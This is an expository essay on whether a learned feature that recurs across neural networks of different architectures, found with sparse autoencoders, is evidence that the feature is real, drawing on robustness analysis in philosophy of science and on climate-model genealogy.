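# Agreement between model architectures as evidence that learned features are robust

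## What it means for two models to learn the same feature

A neural network trained on a large body of data develops internal parts that respond to particular things in its input, such as a curve in a photograph, the word "in" when it marks a place, or a group of genes involved in cell division. Researchers who find such a part in one network often look for it in a second network with a different design. If they find it there too, they usually take the match as evidence that the part reflects something real rather than an accident of the first network. The strength of this evidence depends on what counts as the same part and on how different the two networks really are.

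Most of the networks in question are foundation models. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) introduced the term in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* for any model trained on broad data, usually without human labels, that people can adapt to many tasks. Their examples included the language models BERT and GPT-3. They chose the word "foundation" because such a model is unfinished on its own and other systems build on it.

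A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using weights set during training, and passes on a new list. The list a layer produces for a given input is its activation, and each position in the list is a neuron, or unit. The architecture is the network's design, including how many layers it has, how wide they are, and how information moves between them. A transformer lets each position in a text draw directly on other positions. A state-space model carries a running summary along the text and updates it at every step, and a convolutional network slides small filters across an image. The architecture does not include the training data, the objective (such as predicting the next word), or the random seed, which sets the starting weights and often the order of the data.

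### Features and superposition

Some neurons respond to almost only one concept, while others, called polysemantic neurons, respond to several unrelated ones. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes both kinds in an image classifier called InceptionV1. Some of its neurons fire for curves at one orientation and for little else. Another fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. When researchers generated images to excite that neuron as strongly as possible, they got whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no feature common to all of them.

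An example from Olah and colleagues suggests why polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, form. A middle layer of InceptionV1 has a clean car detector, which looks for windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the car signal is spread over several neurons that mostly respond to dogs. Cars and dogs rarely appear in the same spot, so later layers can still tell them apart, and the network doesn't need a separate neuron for cars. Olah and colleagues named this superposition.

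Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, reproduced the effect in very small networks. They gave a network five features to store in two numbers. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five and arranged them as a pentagon. The directions in a regular pentagon lie 72 degrees apart, so a feature active at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 on each of its neighbours. This interference does little harm if neighbours are rarely active together. Large networks can pack in far more features this way, because a space of n dimensions has only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out,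 rare features are the natural candidates for packing, while frequent ones may need their own directions with less interference.

A feature is a direction or unit in a model's internal activity that responds to one recognisable property of the input. A single neuron is a direction that runs along one axis. Elhage and colleagues found the word "feature" hard to define, but leaned towards defining it as a property of the input to which any sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. This definition makes recurrence across networks part of the meaning of "feature", so anyone who adopts it cannot then present recurrence as a discovery.

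### How a sparse autoencoder separates features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo the packing. It is a small second network, which researchers train on the activations of the first while the first stays frozen. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, where every entry is a direction. The top-k version from Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, has two steps. For an activation x of d numbers and a dictionary of n entries, with n usually much larger than d:

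- encoder: z = TopK( E(x − b) )
- decoder: x̂ = Dz + b

The matrix E gives x a score for every dictionary entry. TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets the others to zero, so at most k of the n numbers in z are nonzero. The columns of D are the dictionary entries, b is a learned offset, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts E, D and b to reduce the squared error ‖x − x̂‖². Instead of using TopK, earlier SAEs set negative scores to zero and penalized the total size of z, which had the side effect of shrinking the remaining scores. Some recent versions, such as the one in *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026), remove negative scores before applying TopK.

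Suppose a layer has two neurons and a dictionary of three entries, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder uses the same three directions as the decoder, with k = 1 and b = 0, and the activation is x = (6.8, 7.4).

- Score: E x = (6.8, 7.4, 10)
- Keep the largest: z = (0, 0, 10)
- Decode: x̂ = 10 × (0.6, 0.8) = (6, 8)

The squared error is 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, which is about 1% of x's squared length of 101. Both neurons were strongly active, but an observer could not have told from either one which concept was present. With the third dictionary entry, the observer can. Real dictionaries are much bigger. Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million entries on activations from GPT-4.

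A small reconstruction error does not show that the dictionary entries are the right ones. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide dictionary with k = 1 could reconstruct everything perfectly by holding an entry for every possible activation, yet it would reveal no structure. The features an SAE learns depend partly on n, k and its random initialization. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) report in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* that earlier work had found a notable share of SAE features in only one SAE.

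### What "the same" means here

Suppose SAEs on two image models each find a direction for curves. The two directions will not match as lists of numbers, because the layers may differ in width, and even at equal width the coordinates can be arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues explain why this is so for word embeddings (the vectors that stand for words inside a language model). Multiplying the embedding by an invertible matrix, and the weights that follow by the inverse, changes the coordinates but leaves the model's behaviour identical. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) shows the effect with principal component analysis, a standard way to find the main axes of a cloud of points. Analysing several models separately gives closely similar pictures, but applying one model's axes to the others does not.

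Researchers compare what the features do by feeding both models the same test inputs and checking whether the two features respond to the same ones. (Other scores compare whole layers without picking out features.) A feature that passes under a stated matching rule is called a consensus feature, and one that depends on a single model's seed, design or training run is called idiosyncratic. The check can match features that are different. In an early example from Olah and colleagues, a detector for fur texture and a detector for dog bodies would fire on many of the same photographs, even though they are importantly different features.

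### The inference, and three meanings of "robust"

The usual argument is that when two separately trained models with different architectures both contain a feature, the feature is not an accident of either model's seed or design, because such an accident would be unlikely to appear in the other model.

Kendiukhov (2026) gives a typical statement of the argument in *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?*, which compares scGPT and Geneformer, two models of gene expression in single cells. Kendiukhov argues that if both models arrive at a similar arrangement of genes, that arrangement "almost certainly reflects real biology", much as two independently drawn maps of a city that agree on the landmarks are good evidence for the landmarks. *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Kendiukhov,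 2026) applies the same reasoning to connections between SAE features, treating agreement as a sign of genuine functional relationships "rather than model-specific artifacts".

Papers use both "different architectures" and "separately trained" loosely. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026) describes how scGPT and Geneformer differ in depth, width, input format and training objective. Both are transformers, however, and a transformer and a state-space model differ much more in design. Papers call either pair "different architectures". *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) explains that, by convention in this literature, separately trained models have distinct architectures, objectives and ways of curating data, but not necessarily separate data sources, because complete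 independence is unattainable at the present scale. Two such models may therefore have learned from the same data.

People also tend to strengthen the conclusion, moving within a sentence or two from saying that a feature is no accident of either model to saying that it is real biology. The word "robust" makes this easier because people use it for at least three different claims.

The simplest claim is that the feature recurs. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) arranges recurrence into nested levels. A researcher can retrain the SAE on the same model, retrain the model from a new seed, or change the architecture, and each step includes the variation from the steps before it. If a feature disappears when only the SAE's seed changes, there is little point in testing whether it survives a change of architecture.

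A stronger claim is that the feature reflects a regularity in the data rather than an effect of the extraction method. Recurrence alone doesn't establish this, since researchers normally run the same method on both models. If each sparse autoencoder (SAE) has to describe every input with exactly 32 dictionary entries, both might split one broad concept into similar fragments. The fragments would then match across models because both SAEs had the same 32-entry requirement.

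The most ambitious claim is that the feature is true of the world. But even real regularities in data can mislead. Many web pages repeat that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, so two language models could well share a feature that groups the Wall with things visible from space. That feature would reflect the data and still be wrong. A less obvious example comes from biology. Genes whose activity rises and falls together across cells are co-expressed, but this does not mean that one controls the other. In *Causal Circuit Tracing*, Kendiukhov tested the models' internal connections against experiments that reduce gene activity, and concluded that the models encode co-expression rather than causal regulation. The same paper treats agreement between the two models as a mark of genuine functional relationships, which is consistent with that conclusion only if "genuine" means something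 weaker than causal. Lan and colleagues avoid this difficulty by reserving the term "true features" for the ground truth that models might be approaching, and saying that they do not measure it.

A feature found in only one of two models can still represent a real property. If the property is rare, only one of the models, perhaps the larger one, might learn a feature for it.

Elsewhere in machine learning, "robust" has a fourth meaning, which is resistance to adversarial inputs, or inputs that someone has altered slightly to cause an error. A feature could lack this kind of robustness even if it recurred in every model anyone has examined.

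### From convergent learning to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Li, Yosinski and colleagues studied this question before foundation models, in *Convergent Learning* (2015). They trained four image classifiers with the same architecture and dataset, varying only the random initialization. The networks' accuracies were within 0.2 percentage points of each other, so the researchers asked whether the networks had also learned similar features. They used "convergent learning" to mean that the networks' features are individually similar, or that small groups of features span similar spaces. Some features appeared reliably across networks, while others appeared in only one. Because all four networks shared an architecture, the experiment tested only the effect of random initialization.

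In 2020, Olah and colleagues stated the idea as a general hypothesis, universality, which claims that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". A circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them. They called the claim speculative and their evidence anecdotal, since it was mainly that curve detectors, and detectors for a boundary between fine and coarse texture, had appeared in four image architectures, all of them convolutional. They cared whether universality was true because the answer determines what kind of research makes sense. If it holds in a strong form, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features. If it mostly fails, they would have to study a few important models one by one and start again whenever those models change. Wang and colleagues later studied the question in language models by comparing a transformer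 with Mamba, a state-space model.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a reason why networks should agree, which convergent learning and universality do not provide. It argues that networks with different objectives, data and even modalities are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces". The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only shadows on a wall. In the analogy, images and text are the shadows, and models come to represent the world that casts them. An earlier idea, the "Anna Karenina scenario", was that all well-performing networks might represent the world in the same way. Huh and colleagues add that this common representation reflects the reality behind the data. They expect the convergence to strengthen as models grow, for three reasons: fewer representations work for many tasks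 than for a few, larger models can better reach whatever optimum exists, and deep networks tend towards simple solutions.

They also say what a "statistical model of reality" could be, for an idealised world. Events happen in sequence, and every sensor turns each event into exactly one observation and never gives two events the same one. A model learns to tell observations that occur close together in time from observations paired at random. At its optimum, its representation f satisfies

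⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ = log [ P(a | b) / P(a) ] + constant

where the left side measures how similar the model makes observations a and b. The logarithm on the right is their pointwise mutual information, which is high when seeing b makes a much more likely than usual. Because the sensors lose nothing, the right side comes out the same for pictures as for words, and models of either kind end up with the same similarities. Even in this best case, though, what the models share is a record of which events go together. It does not say which event causes which, and that is the same gap as the one between co-expression and regulation.

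Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real sensors lose information. For example, no photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". They also restrict their argument to models that have to do well at many tasks. A special-purpose system, such as their example of a bioinformatics model that predicts protein structure, may get by on shortcuts.

Later papers have mostly argued over the word "reality". *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) distinguishes a modest reading of the hypothesis, on which models converge on the statistical structure behind their observations, from a strong one, on which they recover the structure of reality. It finds that the hypothesis has not yet met the standard for the strong reading. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but rejects the Platonic interpretation as unmotivated, and *Revisiting the Platonic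 Representation Hypothesis* (2026) proposes what it calls an Aristotelian view instead. On the modest reading, shared features are robust in the sense that they reflect the data, but it would take the strong reading to make them true of the world.

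## When agreement between models counts as evidence

Finding a feature in a second model should make a researcher more confident that the feature reflects something real. How much more confident depends mostly on the chance that the second model would contain the feature even if it were an artefact. An artefact here is a feature that comes from how people built, trained or examined the models, not from the structure it seems to represent.

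### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a feature reflecting real structure has a 0.8 probability of appearing in any one model, and an artefact has a 0.2 probability. A researcher starts with even odds that a candidate feature is real, looks for it in model A, and finds it. A real feature is four times as likely as an artefact to appear there, so the odds rise from 1:1 to 4:1, a probability of 0.80 that the feature is real. The factor of four is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the feature is real divided by its probability if the feature is an artefact. By Bayes' rule, each new observation multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio.

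Next she finds the feature in model B. If the models are independent, the ratio is four again, so the odds become 16:1 and her confidence rises to 0.94. Independence here means that an artefact's presence in A doesn't make its presence in B more likely, and that the same is true of a real feature.

For artefacts, the condition fails when the models have a common cause, meaning something they share that would make them agree whether or not the feature is true of the world. Both might have learned from the same web pages, for instance. Let c be the probability that an artefact already present in A also appears in B. The probability of finding the feature in both models is then:

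- if it is real: 0.8 × 0.8
- if it is an artefact: 0.2 × c

Dividing one by the other gives (0.8 / 0.2) × (0.8 / c). Model A contributes the factor 0.8 / 0.2, as before, so the second model's weight is 0.8 / c.

| Chance c that the artefact recurs in B | Weight of B | Confidence after both models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (independent) | 4 | 0.94 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 0.89 |
| 0.7 | 1.14 | 0.82 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.80 |
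| 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.78 |

When c is 0.7, finding the feature in B raises confidence only from 0.80 to 0.82, and when c is 0.8 it adds nothing. Above 0.8, agreement counts slightly against the feature, because artefacts then recur more reliably than real features do. A common cause also makes failure to find the feature in B less informative. The likelihood ratio for that result is 0.2 / (1 − c). With independent models the ratio is 0.25, and confidence falls back to 0.50, but when c is 0.7 confidence falls only to 0.73.

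The 0.8 in the numerator is also an assumption. A real regularity that A has learned is probably one of the easier ones to learn, so B's chance of having learned it may be higher than 0.8. That chance can't exceed 1, so the weight of B is at most 1 / c. If c is 0.7, confidence can reach at most 0.85.

Researchers rarely know c, because estimating it would take a set of features already known to be artefacts. Its value also depends on what they mean by "real". If they mean only that a feature reflects the data, shared data is harmless. But if the feature has to be true of the world, errors in the data produce artefacts, and two models trained on the same data will probably both learn them. A single match can therefore be good evidence that a feature reflects the data but almost no evidence that it is true of the world.

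### Independent lies

Philosophers of science have debated this kind of inference for decades under the name "robustness analysis". The models they discuss are mostly sets of equations, not neural networks, but the problem of telling a finding from an artefact is the same.

Every usable model in population biology contains false simplifications, so any result might come from the simplifications and not from the biology. *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (Levins, 1966) proposed treating one problem with several models that simplify in different ways but share a biological assumption. If the models led to similar results, Levins called the result a robust theorem. In his widely quoted phrase, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." One such result was that species in an uncertain environment evolve to live in a broad range of conditions. Levins derived it from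 a model with two distinct environments, another with a continuous range of environments, and a third that specified the genetics, with one gene in two variants.

Levins also described a case of agreement that he did not trust. The standard equation for a population growing towards a ceiling implies that species able to multiply faster have smaller populations on average. Another researcher had shown that the same result holds in a system of many predators and prey with no such ceiling. But Levins noticed that both results had the same cause. In the equations, a high growth rate also makes a population that has grown too large crash faster, an effect nobody had intended when defining the growth rate. Adding a term for outside predators could reverse the result. Levins found the shared cause by reading the equations, but researchers can seldom inspect trained networks so easily.

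Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, extended the idea from equations to instruments, experiments and the senses, and explained its appeal with a calculation. If each step of an argument has a probability p of being wrong, a chain of m steps is sound with probability (1 − p)^m. If p is 0.1, a ten-step chain is sound only about 35% of the time. But if m independent routes lead to the same conclusion and each fails with probability p, they all fail with probability p^m, which is one in a thousand for three routes.

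This calculation depends heavily on the routes being independent. If there is a 5% chance that they all rest on the same false assumption, then the chance that they all fail cannot drop below 5%, however many routes there are. Wimsatt called the result of overlooking this "illusory robustness", and his main example is a debate about group selection, which is natural selection between groups of organisms. Almost all of a dozen mathematical models implied that group selection should rarely matter in nature. Then the biologist Michael Wade ran experiments with flour beetles in which group selection could overpower opposing individual selection. Wade found five simplifying assumptions that many of the models shared. Every model made at least three of them, and five models made all five. The assumptions were biologically unrealistic, and each one worked against group selection. Some of the modellers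 had been sympathetic to group selection, so their differing opinions had not made their models independent. Wimsatt blamed shared habits of simplification, such as thinking of a group as just a collection of individuals.

### The case against, and Levins's reply

The biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober criticised robustness analysis in 1993. Weisberg's *Robustness Analysis* (2005) sets out their main argument. Suppose several models all imply a result R. If at least one of the models is true, then R is true. If all of them are false, or if nobody knows whether any of them is true, their agreement is no evidence about R. Modellers turn to robustness analysis because all their models are idealised, and therefore strictly false, so it seems to fail in the cases they need it for.

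They also objected that Levins's models are not independent, because he required them to share a biological assumption. Bycroft (2010), in *Going Outside the Model*, considers this the more serious objection.

In *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, Levins (1993) rejected the division of models into true and false because most models are partly true. Let C be the core that all the models share, and V₁, V₂ and so on the parts that vary. If C implies a result R when combined with each of the V's, and the V's cover every admissible alternative, then C implies R on its own. If the V's cover only a wide range of alternatives, C probably implies R in most cases. On this account, agreement supports the claim that if C is true, then R is true, but the evidence for C itself has to come from observation.

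Weisberg illustrates this with equations for predators and prey. In the simplest version, the average number of predators per prey animal is

rb / m

where r is the growth rate of the prey, m is the death rate of the predators, and b is the rate at which predators turn captured prey into offspring. A pesticide that kills both species lowers r and raises m, so the ratio falls and the prey gain ground. If the modeller adds a ceiling K on the prey population, the ratio becomes

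r ( b/m − 1/(aK) )

where a is the rate at which predators catch prey. A pesticide lowers this as well. The simple model also predicts that both populations will oscillate forever, and that prediction disappears once there is a ceiling. So the effect of the pesticide follows from the part the models have in common, while the endless oscillation depended on leaving out the ceiling. Whether the result applies to real sharks and cod is still a question for observation.

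Levins's reply implies a problem for comparisons between neural networks. Let C be everything two networks share, and V everything that differs between them. Finding the same feature in both is evidence that it comes from C. Levins could choose his C, and he built it from biological assumptions that he had other reasons to believe or wanted to test. The C of two foundation models includes whatever structure both have learned from the world, but also any shared training data, with its mistakes, and the method the researcher used to extract the features. Agreement alone doesn't show which of these the feature comes from.

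### Ruling out one rival at a time

In *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, Schupbach argues that both sides have paid too much attention to independence. His main example is Brownian motion. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water and suspected that the motion was peculiar to the plant he was studying, whose grains were unusually large and cylindrical. He tried pollen from other plants, and those grains moved too. The motion could still have come from a sexual drive in pollen or a vital force in living matter, so Brown tested inorganic material, including a fragment of the Sphinx, and found the same motion. Decades later, physicists explained it by the movement of molecules in the liquid.

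Each of these experiments was useful because it could rule out an explanation that the earlier ones had not, even though the experiments were far from independent. Two of them might have used the same water, lighting and way of suspending the particles, so a flaw in one would probably have been a flaw in the other. Schupbach bases his definition of robustness on ruling out rival explanations. A new detection adds to robustness if the favoured hypothesis strongly predicts it and some remaining rival strongly predicts that it will fail. When the detection succeeds, the rival's probability drops to nearly zero. If the two hypotheses are mutually exclusive, confidence in the favoured one then rises by an amount that depends on how plausible the rival was to begin with and how well it fitted the earlier evidence.

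This also explains where the number c in the worked example could come from. After finding the feature in model A, the researcher has 0.20 of doubt left. Suppose 0.14 of that is the probability that an error in the training data produced the feature, in which case any model trained on that data will have it. The other 0.06 is the probability that the feature is an accident of A's random seed, which would not recur. The chance c that the artefact reappears in a model B trained on the same data is then 0.14 / 0.20, or 0.7. When the researcher finds the feature in B, she can rule out the seed, and her confidence rises to 0.82, with all the remaining doubt now about the data.

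Finding the feature in a third model trained on the same data lowers confidence slightly, to 0.79, because the data error was certain to produce it, while a real feature might not have appeared. If the third model learned from different data, where the artefact has only a 0.2 chance of appearing, finding the feature raises confidence to 0.95. Ten models that differ only in their seeds may therefore be weaker evidence than two models chosen to differ in the suspected source of the artefact.

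Philosophers still disagree about how well this reasoning carries over from experiments to theoretical models. Dethier, in *The Unity of Robustness*, argues that the strength of the evidence depends on the same factors in both settings, while Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, argues that Schupbach's account has limits when applied to models. *Derivational Robustness and Independence* takes a position in between, holding that agreement can raise confidence somewhat even without independence, but that high confidence requires showing that every false assumption is independent. The worked example is similar. A partly dependent second model raised confidence from 0.80 to 0.82, and only an independent one raised it to 0.94.

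### Climate-model genealogy

Climate science is the best-studied case of models that agree partly because of common ancestry. Schupbach cites a survey of six leading climate journals that found 118 articles since 1990 that cite agreement between models as a reason for confidence in their results. Yet many of these models are related. As PCIC's *Climate Model Genealogy* (2024) explains, different models may use the same ocean or atmosphere component, or the same code for chemical reactions in the air. Some modelling groups get this code directly from another group, and others recreate it from published results, so two models can be related even if their groups never shared code.

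Masson and Knutti (2011), in *Climate model genealogy*, found that this ancestry is visible in the models' output. They grouped models by how similarly surface temperature or rainfall varied over space and time in their control simulations (baseline runs). The groups reproduced many of the known relationships. Models from the same institution resembled each other strongly, as did models with versions of the same atmospheric component and successive versions of a single model.

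Kuma (2022), in *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity*, traced the code ancestry of 167 climate models and identified 12 main families. Models in the same family often had similar climate properties, and this dependence was more pronounced in the newer of two rounds of the international project that compares climate models. Kuma proposes giving weight to families and shared code instead of counting every model equally, so that a large family doesn't dominate the average just because it has many members. Sanderson, Knutti and Caldwell address the same problem of duplicated code in *A Representative Democracy to reduce interdependency in a multi-model ensemble*.

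Models with shared ancestry can agree because what they inherited is correct, as when climate models share the same correct physics. The philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd has argued that agreement among 14 climate models, all of which treat greenhouse gases as a key cause of warming, supports the conclusion that the gases cause warming in the real world. The philosopher Wendy Parker was more doubtful, concluding in a 2011 paper that agreement among the models of the time did not, by itself, justify much more confidence in their predictions about future climate. Winsberg (2021), in *What does robustness teach us in climate science*, favours an explanatory account like Schupbach's, in which each further model is judged by the alternative explanation it rules out.

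Foundation models can be related too, although shared code is usually the least important connection. Two language models from rival companies may both be transformers trained on much of the same web text. A researcher who counts them as two independent sources makes the same mistake as a climate scientist who counts two models from one family separately.

### Aligned, converging and accurate

Even when a comparison excludes ancestry, readers can conclude more than the evidence supports. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* separates several claims that are easy to confuse. Models are aligned if their representations have a common structure. They are converging if the amount of common structure is growing. The common structure is accurate if it represents the world correctly. Convergence and accuracy both require alignment, but neither requires the other. Models could become more alike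 while sharing the same mistakes, and a common structure could be accurate without growing.

The paper adds two stronger claims. The first is that the common structure is becoming more accurate. This presupposes that the structure is accurate, but not that the models are converging. The second is that the common structure represents the fundamental structure of reality, which is how the paper interprets the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. The paper criticizes Huh and colleagues for defending all five claims without clearly distinguishing them.

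*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* uses the word "dragon" as an example of alignment without any corresponding object. Language models place the word near "serpent" and "monster" in English and near "serpente" and "monstro" in Portuguese, and image models place pictures of dragons near pictures of serpents and monsters. The models agree even though dragons don't exist. The paper attributes this agreement to how people make texts and pictures. Things that occur together in human experience, including in stories, also occur together in what people write and draw, and models learn these patterns.

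Claims of alignment, convergence and accuracy need different kinds of evidence. A single comparison between two models can show alignment. Showing convergence takes a series of comparisons, for instance across models of increasing size. To show accuracy, researchers have to check the shared structure against something outside the models, such as a laboratory experiment. The 0.94 in the worked example is evidence of accuracy only if the two models' errors, including any errors in their data, are independent.

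### What a comparison has to exclude

On Schupbach's account, a match is informative only to the extent that it rules out rival explanations. At least six rival explanations could account for a feature that appears in two foundation models.

- Chance. Two dictionaries of 10,000 features each contain 100 million possible pairs. If an unrelated pair has a one-in-a-million chance of passing the matching rule, about 100 pairs will pass by luck. Researchers estimate this number with a permutation test, which shuffles the pairing between the two models' data.
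- The extraction method. Two sparse autoencoders with the same settings can produce matching fragments. If a different method finds the same feature in one of the models, this explanation becomes much less likely.
- Shared test inputs. If every test photograph of a cow also shows grass, then a cow feature in one model and a grass feature in the other will respond to the same photographs. The remedy is to add photographs of cows on beaches and of empty fields.
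- Shared design. Two transformers may organise information in the same way because they are transformers. A match between scGPT and Geneformer leaves this possibility open, while a match between a transformer and a state-space model is better evidence against it.
- Shared data. To rule out a falsehood that both models learned from the same text, researchers need models with separate training data, and even separate collections may repeat the same mistake if their writers had a common source.
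- Shared objective. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* notes that one common way of training word embeddings amounts to factorising a table of which words appear together. Any two models trained that way would tend to reproduce the patterns in such a table, including those that say little about what the words refer to. A model trained on a different task, such as classifying images, would be under less pressure to reproduce them.

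## Matching individual features across models

To find which features two models share, researchers can train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on each model and compare the features the SAEs learn. Most published comparisons follow roughly the same steps, and several of these steps can affect the result.

1. Feed both models the same test inputs.
2. Align the positions. Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If both models use the same tokenizer (the program that does the splitting), the 57th token is the same for both. If they don't, the researcher has to compare larger units, for example with one activation vector per sentence.
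3. Record how strongly each feature fires at each position. Every feature becomes a list of N numbers, where N is the number of positions.
4. Correlate every feature of model A with every feature of model B.
5. Choose a matching rule, which decides which pairs to consider.
6. Set a threshold, such as 0.7, and discard pairs that score below it.
7. Report the share of A's features that have a match in B, and the share of B's that have one in A.

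The usual score in step 4 is the Pearson correlation. For features with activations a and b, it is

r = mean[ (a − ā)(b − b̄) ] / (s_a · s_b)

where ā and b̄ are the average activations and s_a and s_b are the standard deviations. The score runs from −1 to 1 and ignores scale, so two features still score 1 if one always fires twice as strongly as the other.

After rescaling every list to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a researcher can compute the whole table of correlations with one matrix multiplication. In *Explaining How Visual, Textual and Multimodal Encoders Share Concepts*, Cornet, Besançon and Le Borgne (2025) compared two models, each with 24 layers and 8,192 features per layer. They computed the correlations for all of the roughly 39 billion pairs in about ten minutes.

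### Activations or dictionary vectors

Each SAE feature also has a dictionary vector, and these vectors can be compared directly when two SAEs are trained on the same model. The standard score is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Between models it is often undefined because the vectors have different numbers of entries. For example, a dictionary vector has 512 entries for the language model Pythia-70m and 768 for the larger Pythia-160m.

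Even when two models have the same width, their coordinates are arbitrary. If one two-neuron model represents curves along (1, 0) and another represents them along (0, 1), the cosine similarity between the two directions is 0, even if both features have the same activation on every photograph. The correlation between their activations would still be 1, because an activation is a single number per input, whatever coordinates the model uses.

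Correlation has the drawback of depending on the test inputs, as with the fur and dog detectors that fire on many of the same photographs. The choice between correlation and cosine similarity made little difference in *Beyond SAEs* (2026), which compared methods for training dictionaries on an image model by how well their features recurred across seeds. Pairing features by cosine similarity ranked the methods in the same order as pairing them by how strongly they fired on 50,000 images. This comparison was within one model, where both kinds of pairing are available.

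### Four matching rules

For illustration, suppose model A has features for dogs, fur and cars, while model B has features for pets, dog collars and cars. Over a set of photographs, their correlations are:

| | B: pets | B: collars | B: cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: dogs | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| A: fur | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| A: cars | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

With a threshold of 0.7, four common rules give four different answers.

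| Rule | How it works | Accepted pairs | Share of A matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best match | Each A feature takes the B feature with the highest correlation | dogs–pets, fur–pets | 2 of 3 |
| Mutual best match | Each feature must be the other's best match | dogs–pets | 1 of 3 |
| One-to-one assignment | Every feature gets a different partner, and the total correlation is as high as possible | dogs–collars, fur–pets | 2 of 3 |
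| Shared label | The two features have the same description | cars–cars | 1 of 3 |

The best-match rule can pair several features with the same partner, which can make two models look more alike than they are. The result also depends on which model the matching starts from. Starting from B, the accepted pairs would be pets–dogs and collars–dogs. Requiring a mutual best match removes both problems, but it drops the fur feature, whose only close counterpart is a better match for the dogs feature.

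One-to-one assignment breaks up the strongest pair in the table. Pairing dogs with collars and fur with pets gives a total of 0.80 + 0.85 + 0.60 = 2.25, while keeping dogs with pets gives at most 0.90 + 0.30 + 0.60 = 1.80. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method, finds the best assignment without trying every possibility. One-to-one assignment gives every feature a partner even when no good one exists, so it needs a threshold. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows that separate assignments based on the SAEs' encoder and decoder vectors can give a feature the same partner even when the similarities are only moderate.

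The label rule accepts the one pair that the other rules reject. A correlation of 0.60 could mean that one of the car features also fires for buses. Labels are convenient when both models share a vocabulary, as with the gene features of scGPT and Geneformer, but a broad label can match features that behave quite differently.

Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would make the car pair count as a match under every correlation-based rule. The share of features that match is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper also reports the matching rule, the threshold and the direction of matching.

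### A transformer compared with Mamba

Wang and colleagues used the best-match rule to compare a transformer, Pythia-160M, with Mamba-130M. The models use the same tokenizer, so their positions are easy to align. Both were trained on the same text collection, the Pile, so the comparison varies the architecture but not the data.

The researchers trained an SAE with 24,576 features on each of Pythia's 12 layers and Mamba's 24 layers. They ran 1 million tokens through both models and, for each Pythia feature, searched all of Mamba's layers for the most correlated feature. With 589,824 candidates, the highest correlation will be above zero even by chance. To find out how far above, the researchers replaced Mamba's SAE with a random one of the same size and sparsity, and estimated that the average highest correlation would then exceed 0.196 less than 1% of the time.

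They also ran two reference comparisons. One kept the Pythia model and retrained only the SAEs from a new seed, and the other used a Pythia model from a separate training run. The table gives the average best-match correlation in the main experiment, with a different type of SAE, and with 2.8-billion-parameter models.

| What differs | Main experiment | TopK SAEs | 2.8B models |
|---|---|---|---|
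| SAE seed only | 0.806 | 0.726 | 0.878 |
| SAE and model training run | 0.725 | 0.680 | 0.847 |
| SAE, training run and architecture | 0.681 | 0.643 | 0.792 |

In the main experiment, the cross-architecture score is 0.681, which is 0.319 short of a perfect 1. Retraining the SAE accounts for 0.194 of that gap, using another training run of the model adds 0.081, and changing the architecture adds only 0.044. Without this breakdown, a reader might attribute the whole gap to the architecture. The architecture's effect could be somewhat larger than 0.044, however, because Mamba has twice as many layers as the second Pythia model, which gives each feature more chances of a high match.

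For more than 60% of Pythia's features, the best match in Mamba scored within 0.05 of the best match in the other Pythia model. Matches also tended to occur at similar relative depths, so a feature in Pythia's fourth layer usually had its best match around Mamba's eighth. Individual neurons matched much less closely than SAE features, with an average score of 0.291.

The average also depended on the direction of the search. It was 0.68 from Pythia to Mamba and 0.74 from Mamba to Pythia, a difference Wang and colleagues attribute to Mamba having a larger share of simple features. With RWKV, which combines ideas from transformers and recurrent networks, the averages were 0.61 from Pythia to RWKV and 0.49 in the other direction.

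The high averages come disproportionately from simple features. When Wang and colleagues inspected matches close to 1, they mostly found features that fire on a single token, such as a punctuation mark or a word ending. Features that GPT-4o rated as simpler also tended to match better. This weakens the result as evidence about deeper structure, because features that identify common tokens are useful in any two models with the same tokenizer.

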